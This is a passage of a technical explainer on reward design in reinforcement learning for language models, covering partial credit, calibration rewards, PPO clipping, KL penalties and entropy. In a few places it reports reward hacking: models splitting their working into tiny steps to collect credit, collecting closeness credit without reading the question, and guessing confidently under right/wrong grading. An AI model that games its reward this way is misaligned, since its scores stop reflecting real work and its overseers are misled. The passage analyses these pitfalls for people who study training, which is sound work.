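VPPO rewards the correct opening of a wrong response as well as sparing it the penalty. Tokens in a correct response get a value of 1, those in the correct opening of a wrong response get 0.5, and those from the first error onward get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average value. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and the correct opening takes up a third of each of the others. The average is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, so the advantages are +0.625 for correct responses, +0.125 for the correct openings and −0.375 for the remaining tokens.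 If all eight responses were wrong, the openings would get +0.33 and the rest −0.17, so VPPO still learns from groups that produce no update under GRPO.

On an easy question, the subtraction can make the advantage of a correct opening negative again. With six correct responses out of eight, it would be −0.29. Liu and colleagues found that replacing such values with 0 worked better for a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

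| Model | GRPO, average accuracy | VPPO, average accuracy | GRPO, pass@128 on AIME | VPPO, pass@128 on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 35.4% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 44.8% | 68.1% | 70.6% |

The gains, averaged over eight sets of problems, are modest but appear for every model. Two other methods used the same kind of information to adjust a single score for the whole response, and did worse than GRPO in five of six comparisons. This suggests that the benefit comes from applying the penalty to the right part of the response. But the results can't separate the effect of penalising less from that of rewarding correct openings.

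Rewarding the openings also led the model to split its working into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error and into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by not rewarding the end of each opening. The method also depends on the second model to find the error and on responses having numbered steps.

Xie, You and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, propose a way to choose which tokens to penalise most without using a second model. They compared right and wrong responses to the same AIME problems and marked the first error in each wrong one. The model was about equally sure of its next token in both until the error, but became less sure afterwards in the wrong responses. Much of the uncertainty in a failed attempt thus results from the error, so ACPO puts heavier penalties on tokens the model was confident about.

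Both methods penalise some parts of a response more than others, but they differ in which parts. VPPO penalises everything from the first error onward, including the uncertain part that ACPO mostly spares. ACPO penalises confident correct steps before the error, which VPPO doesn't penalise. ACPO also limits the penalty on the error itself if the model's confidence was low at that point.

### Which wrong answers teach most

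In the example sum, 75 results from correct working with one missing carry, while 715 is far from any plausible total. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, argue that convincing mistakes like 75 are more useful for training. They trained a separate model with the usual aim reversed, giving the highest scores to well-presented, convincing solutions with wrong answers.

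The researchers then used these solutions in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. Each pair had one correct response and one wrong one, and the update raised the probability of the correct response relative to the wrong one. Unlike giving a sampled response a score of −1, this update doesn't penalise an opening that the two responses share word for word, because the shared words cancel out.

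The starting models had already been through reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over seven tests, five of them in maths:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong answers | Convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43% | 38.86% | 39.89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14% | 28.28% | 32.69% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53% | 24.01% | 24.77% |

Training with convincing wrong answers worked better than training with ordinary ones every time, but it improved on the starting models by only 0.24 to 0.55 points. The gains were also uneven. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11.0% to 14.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 42.7% to 40.9% on a set of olympiad problems.

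In the DPO experiments, ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse, but they were enough for a large improvement in the penalty-only experiments. These results don't directly conflict. The models in the DPO experiments had already learned from earlier training to avoid many of their obvious mistakes, so they had less to learn from another set of wrong answers. The penalty-only runs started from models without that training and kept sampling new mistakes as the model changed.

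## Partial credit and credit for admitting uncertainty

Partial credit gives better wrong answers a higher score than worse ones. For example, 75, which results from one dropped carry, can score higher than 715. Developers can also set a separate score for "I don't know", which gives the model an alternative to guessing.

### What partial credit adds when every attempt fails

Suppose the model starts out much worse at the example sum, with probabilities of 0.02 for 85, 0.50 for 75, 0.10 for 84 and 0.38 for 715. A group of eight responses then has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer, and under right/wrong scoring, a group with no correct answer produces no update.

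If the scorer now gives half a point for each digit in its correct place, and nothing for an answer of the wrong length, the correct answer still scores 1, while 75 and 84 score 0.5 and 715 scores 0. In a group with four 75s, one 84 and three 715s, the mean is 0.31, so each 75 or 84 has an advantage of +0.19 and each 715 has −0.31. The update makes two-digit answers more likely, even though all eight attempts were wrong.

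### Closeness, digits and overlap

Digit credit is one of several ways to grade a final answer. Another is to measure how far the number is from the right one. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, used the formula

closeness = 1 ÷ (1 + |answer − reference| ÷ |reference|)

with 1 in place of the reference's size when that size is below 1. For text, a common choice is token overlap, usually as an F1 score. This combines the share of the response's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the response is "Marie Skłodowska Curie", these shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8.

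| Answer | Right/wrong | Digits in place | Closeness | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 84 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 715 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Overlap adds nothing here, because a number that counts as a single word either matches or doesn't. Closeness puts 84 ahead of 75, although 75 comes from sound working with one step missing and 84 could be a slip anywhere. It is also generous to careless answers. An answer of 0 gets a closeness of 0.5 on every question whose reference is 1 or more, so a model could collect that credit without reading the question. (A later section covers how models exploit loose scores.)

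Jha and Kumar limited this problem by making closeness worth at most 0.10. A correct answer earned 0.30 plus up to 0.15, depending on how many of the four responses to the question agreed with the most common answer. If the correct answer were 85 and the four responses were 85, 75, 75 and 84, the 85 would score 0.375, each 75 would score 0.089 and the 84 would score 0.099.

### Points for correct steps

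Process scoring grades each step of the working, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. A response that adds 8 + 7 = 15 and writes the 5 but doesn't carry the 1 would earn credit for the steps before that mistake.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of scoring the steps of a solution with scoring only its final answer. On GSM8K, the two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers but differed in how often the reasoning was faulty. Feedback on final answers needed less labelling. The paper's best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the previous best.

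In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to MATH problems. They trained one checker on steps and another on final answers, and had each choose the best of up to 1,860 responses per problem. The checker trained on steps chose a correct response for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. This shows that step labels produce a better checker of finished responses, but not that a model learns more from step scores, because they didn't use either checker to train the model that wrote the solutions.

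Human labels on this scale are expensive. A value model, which PPO uses to predict the final score from an unfinished response, can supply step credit without them. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) did this for models that can search an encyclopedia or run code. They divided each attempt into the actions of writing a query, extracting the useful part of the result, and giving the final answer. They applied PPO's advantage formula, with λ = 0, to these actions instead of tokens, so an action's credit is the change it makes in the predicted chance of success.

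In one of their examples, the question is when a film's director was born. The model's search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, but the model extracted only the name. The search query received a credit of +0.28 and the extraction −0.22. A single score for the whole failed attempt would have penalised both steps.

When the credits for an attempt are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel:

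total credit = final score − predicted chance of success at the start

An attempt that ends in a wrong answer therefore never has a positive total, however many good steps it contains. Digit credit has no such limit, and the answer 75 can have a positive advantage because most other responses are worse.

Kumar and colleagues tested their choices on a model with 3 billion parameters, with three runs of each version. The figures are average accuracy on five sets of questions, mostly ones that require looking up several facts or calculating from financial tables:

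| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Credit for the immediate change only (λ = 0) | 48.0% |
| Later changes count for half (λ = 0.5) | 44.8% |
| Final score minus the prediction before the action (λ = 1) | 40.9% |
| Query and extraction share one credit | 46.0% |
| Same number of divisions, placed at line breaks | 43.6% |
| Same number of divisions, placed at random | 42.2% |

The comparison of λ values is well controlled because only λ changed. Separate credit evidently helps, provided the divisions fall between the model's actions. The method also needs accurate predictions. When the researchers skipped the value model's own initial training phase, average accuracy fell to 39.8%. The predictions can separate good failures from bad ones only if some attempts succeed, since a value model trained only on failures should predict 0 everywhere.

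### How a half-right answer can crowd out the right one

The weak starting model also shows what can go wrong with digit credit. Its average score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.32. By the update formula from the earlier section, each answer's logit changes on average by its probability times its score minus this average:

| Answer | Probability | Change, digit credit | Change, right/wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
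| 85 | 0.02 | +0.0136 | +0.0196 |
| 75 | 0.50 | +0.0900 | −0.0100 |
| 84 | 0.10 | +0.0180 | −0.0020 |
| 715 | 0.38 | −0.1216 | −0.0076 |

With digit credit, the wrong answer 75 gets more than six times the push of the correct answer, 85, because the model gives 75 25 times as often, even though it scores only slightly above average. The push on 85 is also smaller than under right/wrong scoring, because the half points raise the average that 85 is compared with. Full closeness credit would be even worse, with a push of +0.14 on 75 and +0.008 on 85.

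Repeating the average update with digit credit gives:

| Updates | Probability of 85 | Probability of 75 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.018 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

For the first 40 updates, the average score rises while accuracy falls. After that, almost every response is 75, so the average score is close to 0.5 and 75 has almost no advantage. The correct answer has an advantage of about 0.5, but the model gives it so rarely that its logit barely moves. Accuracy passes 50% only after roughly 170 updates, compared with about 40 under right/wrong scoring.

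A half-right answer doesn't always have this effect. If all the half-right answers together have probability m and score x, and the correct answer has probability p, the average score is p + mx. The half-right answers score above this average when

x > p ÷ (1 − m)

The same scoring rule can be harmless for one model and harmful for another. For the weak model, the limit is 0.02 ÷ 0.40 = 0.05, so even a tenth of a point would push 75 up. With the original probabilities of the example sum, 85 starts at 0.20 and the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. Half a point is then below the average score, so digit credit pushes 75 down by 0.025 and 85 up by 0.09.

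### A proof that middling answers can stall training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). They considered one question with a best answer, a middling answer and several bad ones, each with its own logit, and followed the average update in very small steps. They compared training on the true scores with training on altered scores, in which the middling answer scores as low as the bad ones.

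Deliberately mis-scoring a half-right answer as worthless can speed up learning. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, training on the true scores takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) to get close to the best possible score, while training on the altered scores takes time of at most order p^(−1). The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks.

"Without limit" overstates the guaranteed effect. If p becomes a hundred times smaller, the first bound grows by a factor of 142 and the second by a factor of 100, so their ratio increases by less than 50%. The proof also assumes that the bad answers start with a combined probability of at most 0.10 and the best answer with less than 0.014. The middling answer must therefore start with a probability of more than 0.88, so the model is nearly stuck already.

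Shang and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulations outside those limits. The middling answer started with a probability of 0.50 and the best answer with 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The middling answer scored 0.8, the best 1 and the rest −1. Probability first concentrated on the middling answer, and it stayed there longer when the best answer started out less likely. When the middling answer scored −1 instead, the probability of the best answer rose directly. The pattern was the same whether the updates used exact averages or single samples.

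The analysis also covers answers that share parameters. If raising the logit of the middling answer also raises that of the best one, the middling answer need not delay learning the best one, and credit for it may even be necessary. If raising one lowers the other, the delay gets longer and the model may never reach the best answer. In a real model, the answers 75 and 85 share most of their working, so the example sum, which gives each of its four answers a separate logit, probably overstates the danger.

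### Two conditions, with and without partial credit

To test this on language models, Shang and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary requests and added the same two conditions to each, such as "the response must start with a verb". They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 responses per request. One scoring rule gave 0.5 for each condition met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

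The outcome depended on the relative difficulty of the two conditions. In one pair, the model had to start with a verb and begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and it met the second condition far less often than the first. With partial credit, it learned only to start with a verb. With all-or-nothing scoring, it learned both conditions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses by chance.

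In another pair, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model met these two conditions about equally often at the start, and both scoring methods worked well. The same contrast between even and uneven pairs appeared in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

These experiments are properly controlled, since only the scoring differed. But the researchers tried several pairs for each model and reported those that showed typical behaviour, so the results don't show how often partial credit causes problems.

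A small calculation suggests why the balance between the conditions matters. Suppose a model meets condition A with probability u and condition B with probability v, independently and with separate parameters. The average push towards meeting A is

partial credit: 0.5 × u × (1 − u)

all-or-nothing: v × u × (1 − u)

Partial credit gives the stronger push when the model meets B less than half the time. If u is 0.1 and v is 0.2, the push is 0.045 with partial credit and 0.018 with all-or-nothing scoring. If B is easy and v is 0.9, the push is still 0.045 with partial credit but 0.081 with all-or-nothing scoring, so the model learns the hard condition faster that way.

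However, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.5 and 1 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1 once every response meets the easy condition. Partial credit must therefore do most of its harm earlier, while the model is learning the easy condition and may be becoming less likely to produce responses that meet the hard one.

### Where partial credit helped

Shang and colleagues also found uneven pairs on which partial credit worked. In one, the response had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. The model quickly learned to meet both conditions with partial credit but failed to with all-or-nothing scoring. All-or-nothing scoring often failed when the model almost never met both conditions at the start, because every response in nearly every group then scored 0.

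They cite work by Sun and colleagues with a starting model that almost never produced a fully correct response. Training with partial credit first and switching to all-or-nothing scoring later gave better results than all-or-nothing scoring from the start. The switch removes the incentive to produce responses that are only partly correct.

The closeness credit in *CADENCE* also helped. Jha and Kumar trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K under the guidance of a larger model. Removing only the closeness credit lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 66.3%, averaged over five runs. The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points over a version with right/wrong scores does not isolate the effect of the closeness credit, because the two versions differed in several other ways.

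Even the controlled result may not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger model guided the small one on every token, which could have steered it away from wrong answers that the closeness credit reinforced. Jha and Kumar also report that only about 12% of wrong responses had a closeness above 0.1. If the reference is 85, any answer from 0 to 849 has a closeness above 0.1, so most wrong responses must have contained no readable number or one that was far off, perhaps because training cut responses off at 192 tokens. The closeness credit may have worked partly by rewarding the model for finishing its response within that limit.

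### Scoring "I don't know"

A model that can decline to answer has a third kind of response, and its score changes what the best behaviour is. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −c, and "I don't know" 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the average score for giving it is p − c × (1 − p). This is above 0 only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer, c | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
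|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that might be right is better on average than declining. At the example sum's original probabilities, the model is right 20% of the time, so it should answer if the penalty is below 0.25 and decline if it is higher.

The previous section showed that a penalty for wrong answers is equivalent to a different baseline when every response is either right or wrong. But when "I don't know" has a fixed score between those for right and wrong answers, the size of the penalty matters even after the software subtracts the average score.

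Policy gradient training moves the model towards the same threshold. Because "I don't know" scores 0, its logit changes on average by minus its probability times the average score. If the model answers correctly often enough to make the average score positive, this logit falls and "I don't know" becomes less likely relative to better responses. If the average is negative, the logit rises.

Declining to answer can also stall training, as other middling responses do. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 85, with probability 0.02, "I don't know" with 0.10 and wrong answers with 0.88, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The average score is −0.86, so the logit of "I don't know" rises by 0.086 and that of 85 by only 0.037. This is the right outcome if the model can't learn to add, but if it could have learned with more practice, the penalty may train it to decline instead.

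### Rewarding accurate confidence

A fixed penalty sets a single threshold for everyone, whereas a user asking about a medicine may want more certainty than one asking about a film. If the model states its confidence, each user can decide whether it is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the score is

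score = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the scores are:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
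| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.60 |

Stating a confidence of 0 amounts to declining, and stating 1 amounts to accepting a penalty of 1. The best choice lies in between, at the true probability. In general, the average score is highest when q equals p, and it is then

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other ways of scoring confidence break that link. Suppose we subtracted the logarithmic penalty, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 20%, would average 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules that reward honest probabilities and have a bounded penalty,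 such as the Brier score.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, accuracy was 63.0% after right/wrong training and 62.1% after RLCR. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after right/wrong training, the same error as a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty.

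A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If it stated 62% for every question and was right 62% of the time, its error would be 0. The Brier score rewards a model for distinguishing between them. If half the answers are certainly right and half certainly wrong, stating 1 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones earns an average reward of 0.50 under the RLCR formula, while stating 0.50 every time earns 0.25.

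### Does right/wrong grading encourage guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. They claim that some errors are statistically unavoidable when a model learns from text, such as errors about a birthday that the text mentions only once. Later training doesn't remove these errors, they argue, because developers aim for high scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that always guesses scores at least as well as an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for declining to answer.

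They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer. This formula comes from solving the rule above for c, so a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. Stating the threshold in the question lets one model learn to adjust how cautious it is to the threshold it is given.

OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

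| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 |

o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the order. The comparison shows how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule, but it can't show that the rule caused the difference between the models, because they differ in many other ways.

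Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that people would soon abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, and that estimating uncertainty well takes extra computation. He thought these drawbacks worth accepting where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine or finance. His objection applies to using a high confidence threshold everywhere. Having the model state its confidence partly addresses this, since it can still give its best guess.

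The update formula also limits how far the argument applies to training. Under right/wrong scoring, the logit of "I don't know" falls in proportion to the average score on the question. If the model never gets a question right, the average is 0 and the update doesn't change that logit. Training directly encourages guessing only on questions the model sometimes gets right, and the habit can spread to questions it never gets right only through shared parameters. Experiments would have to show whether this happens in practice. The RLCR results are more direct evidence that scoring matters, because the researchers changed the score and measured the effect on the model's stated confidence, but they didn't test whether the model would decline to answer.

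## Keeping updates small and answers varied

A batch of scored responses shows how the model answered at the time it generated them. Each update changes the model, so the same scores become less reliable for guiding the next update. Training software therefore limits how much one batch can change the model's probabilities. Developers also try to keep the model from settling on one way of answering too early.

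### Why a large update is risky

Generating responses is slow, so developers often spread one batch over several updates. *DAPO* sampled 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 updates, so the last update used responses from the model as it was 15 updates earlier.

Suppose the model answers 85 to the example sum and scores 1, and the software uses this one response for four updates with no baseline. The probability of 85 rises from 0.20 to 0.44, then to 0.64, 0.74 and 0.80. This does no harm if the working was sound, but if the response reached 85 through two mistakes that cancel out, the updates make those mistakes the model's main method.

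A very large step can also remove a good alternative. The model in the earlier example reaches 85 by a usual method with probability 0.18 and by an unusual one with probability 0.02. At a learning rate of 10, one success with the usual method cuts the probability of the unusual one to about 0.000025, or once in 40,000 attempts, which is too rare for training to bring it back.

The same danger appears in real training runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K at several learning rates. Accuracy at the highest rate peaked after 30 steps and then fell by 10 points. Reusing a batch does less harm. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares one, two and four updates per batch on a 7-billion-parameter model. More updates raised the training score, but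 improved average accuracy on maths tests by less than a point and lowered pass@64.

### Clipping

The usual safeguard starts from the probability ratio:

r = probability of the choice now ÷ its probability when the model produced it

Multiplying each advantage by r corrects for the samples having come from an older version of the model. An answer that is now twice as likely counts double, so the average over old samples estimates how well the new model would do. With a limited number of samples, though, this estimate keeps rising as the model moves towards the sampled answers that happened to score well.

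Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced PPO, removed the incentive to go on moving. For each choice, PPO maximises

the smaller of r × advantage and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. With that value, once a rewarded choice has become 20% more likely, the objective stops growing and the update no longer makes that choice more likely. Similarly, the update stops making a penalised choice less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%.

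| Old probability | A reward stops pushing it up at | A penalty stops pushing it down at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | never (the limit is 1.08) | 0.72 |

Taking the smaller of the two quantities matters when the probability of a choice has moved the wrong way. Suppose 85 should be rewarded, but updates from other responses have lowered its probability from 0.20 to 0.10. Then r is 0.5 and the smaller quantity is the unclipped one, so the update can still raise the probability of 85.

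Clipping doesn't cap the probability itself. The ratio is always 1 at the first update from a batch, so clipping has no effect on that update, however large it is. At a learning rate of 1, a single success raises the probability of 85 from 0.20 to 0.44, past the clipping threshold of 0.24, and clipping only removes the push from later updates. Clipping works in practice because learning rates are tiny and each batch moves the model in many small steps.

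Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, using a scale where an untrained controller scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because one robot ended up far worse than untrained. These were small networks learning to control movement, so the results are weak evidence about the best limit for a language model. When Jin and colleagues removed clipping from a language model's training, its average accuracy on maths was the second highest of the settings they compared. They conclude that clipping is unnecessary for stability when each batch is used for only a few updates.

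### Raising the upper limit

A 20% limit lets a likely token gain much more probability than an unlikely one. *DAPO* notes that a token at 0.90 can rise to 0.999, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The tokens that hit the upper limit in its runs had an average probability below 0.2. Its Clip-Higher method raises the upper limit to 28% but keeps the lower one at 20%, because raising the lower limit too would let penalties push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

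The higher ceiling lets a token with a probability of 0.01 reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds because the limit applies afresh to every batch. A token that rose exactly to its limit in each batch would need 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.50 with the lower ceiling and 16 with the higher one.

*DAPO* reports that the higher limit kept the model's responses more varied, although accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 36% to 38% at that stage of its recipe. Two other sets of experiments support the effect on variety. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit increased variety and removing the lower limit reduced it. Jin and colleagues found the same with smaller changes to the limits, and their largest loss of variety came from widening the lower limit to 28%.

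### The KL penalty

Clipping measures change since the last batch of responses, so a long run can still carry the model far from where it began. The KL penalty measures the total distance from a fixed earlier copy, called the reference model. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL

KL = sum of p × log(p ÷ reference probability) over all the answers

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

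This objective has an exact best solution, which Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, use in their analysis:

best probability = reference probability × e^(score ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

The formula holds because, at the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help. That requires score − β × log(p ÷ reference) to be the same for every answer. For the example sum with β = 1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.405 for 85 and 0.372 for 75. The expression is then 1 − log(0.405 ÷ 0.20) for 85 and 0 − log(0.372 ÷ 0.50) for 75, and both equal about 0.295.

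With scores of 1 and 0, the penalty lets the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of e^(1 ÷ β) and no more:

| Reference probability of the right answer | Best probability, β = 1 | Best probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.9998 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.02 |

A value of β that barely restrains the model on the example sum can therefore limit it to 2% correct answers on a question it almost never answered correctly before. Raising the chance of a correct answer from one in a million to 50% would require a β of about 0.07.

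The formula also preserves variety. The two methods of reaching 85 both score 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and stay in the ratio of nine to one. Without the penalty, every mixture of the two has the same average score, so training can eliminate one of them by chance.

### Relaxing the penalty on a few decisive tokens

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied an addition task in which a model must depart from the reference model to reach the right answer. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits. The model wrote its working in a fixed format called the scratchpad. For 38 + 47, the first line would list the digits [3,8] and [4,7], add 8 + 7 = 15, record 5 and carry 1. The next line would copy the remaining digits, [3] and [4], and continue the addition.

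The researchers then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, scoring each response 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Before this stage, the model correctly answered 98.9% of sums of two seven-digit numbers, 48.8% of sums of two eight-digit numbers and none of two nine-digit numbers.

Most failures came from a few tokens. While copying a long list of digits, the model had to choose between a comma, which continues the list, and a closing bracket, which ends it as if the number were shorter. In other cases it copied the wrong digit. After a mistake on one of these "critical tokens", the final answer was always wrong. The model's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, was on average 0.13 lower on these tokens than elsewhere.

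An ordinary KL penalty discourages change on these tokens as much as on any others. Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied each token's penalty by the reference model's certainty raised to the power of 150. A token with certainty 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with certainty 0.87 keeps almost none.

With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice on two critical tokens often fell back to its starting level, but with the relaxed penalty it rose and stayed high. The researchers used a coefficient of 5, which may explain this. Under the formula for the best solution, that coefficient would let the odds of a right answer grow by only 22%, enough to raise a probability of 48.8% to about 54%. This estimate is rough because their software used an approximation of KL.

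The size of the improvement is less certain. The main text describes it as significant, but the paper shows it only as curves, and an appendix that averages nine runs describes it as slight, with wide margins of error. Powers from 10 to 500 all helped. Performance dropped sharply at 10,000, where even a token with certainty 0.999 has almost no penalty. Training this small model evidently required the penalty on tokens it already handled well.

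Ordinary reasoning may have similar decision points. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that language models are less certain at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", than at other words.

### Why entropy falls

Researchers measure variety with entropy, the sum of −p × log p over all the choices, where p is the probability of each choice. Entropy is 0 when one choice has all the probability. In the arithmetic example, it starts at 1.22. If the probability of the right answer, 85, rose to 0.90 and the wrong answers kept their proportions, entropy would be 0.42, and at 0.99 it would be 0.07. When only one answer is right, entropy has to fall as the model approaches full accuracy. In a real model, many different responses can be correct, so responses can stay varied as accuracy improves.

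*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the change in entropy to the relation between a choice's probability and its advantage. Single updates on the example sum show how this works:

| Update | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 85 at probability 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Penalise 75 at probability 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
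| Penalise 84 at probability 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Reward 85 at probability 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Entropy falls when an update rewards a choice the model already makes often or penalises one it rarely makes. It rises when an update rewards a rare choice or penalises a common one. Cui and colleagues found that updates of the first kind dominated throughout training.

Researchers disagree about which confirming updates lower entropy most. Jin and colleagues identify rewarded tokens as the main cause, which fits the earlier finding that answers stay varied when training uses only penalties. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the fall in entropy to suppressing wrong lines of reasoning. The table shows that both can lower entropy.

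### Does low entropy stop progress?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. The relation between test performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

R = b − a × e^H

where a and b are constants for each model. Fitted to the first 36 updates, the curve predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%. It implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out.

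Low entropy may stall learning by shrinking the updates. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves that the policy gradient can never be larger than twice the entropy, so a model with almost no entropy gets almost no update. But the proof applies equally to a model that is nearly always right and one that is stuck on a wrong answer.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that was trained on its set of written solutions 5.8 times over before reinforcement learning, which left it with very low entropy. Between updates 50 and 200, pass@1 fell from 8.5% to 2.0% and pass@10 from 52.7% to 17.6%. At 2% accuracy, most groups contain only wrong answers and produce no update. This explains why the model didn't recover, but not why its accuracy fell.

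Other runs kept improving at low entropy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, entropy per token fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 within 120 updates and then stayed there, while accuracy continued to rise. Accuracy can also rise without a lasting drop in entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards variety, whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and it ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. The curve that Cui and colleagues found therefore seems to describe training without entropy control, rather than a necessary trade-off between entropy and accuracy.

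### More randomness can mean more bad answers

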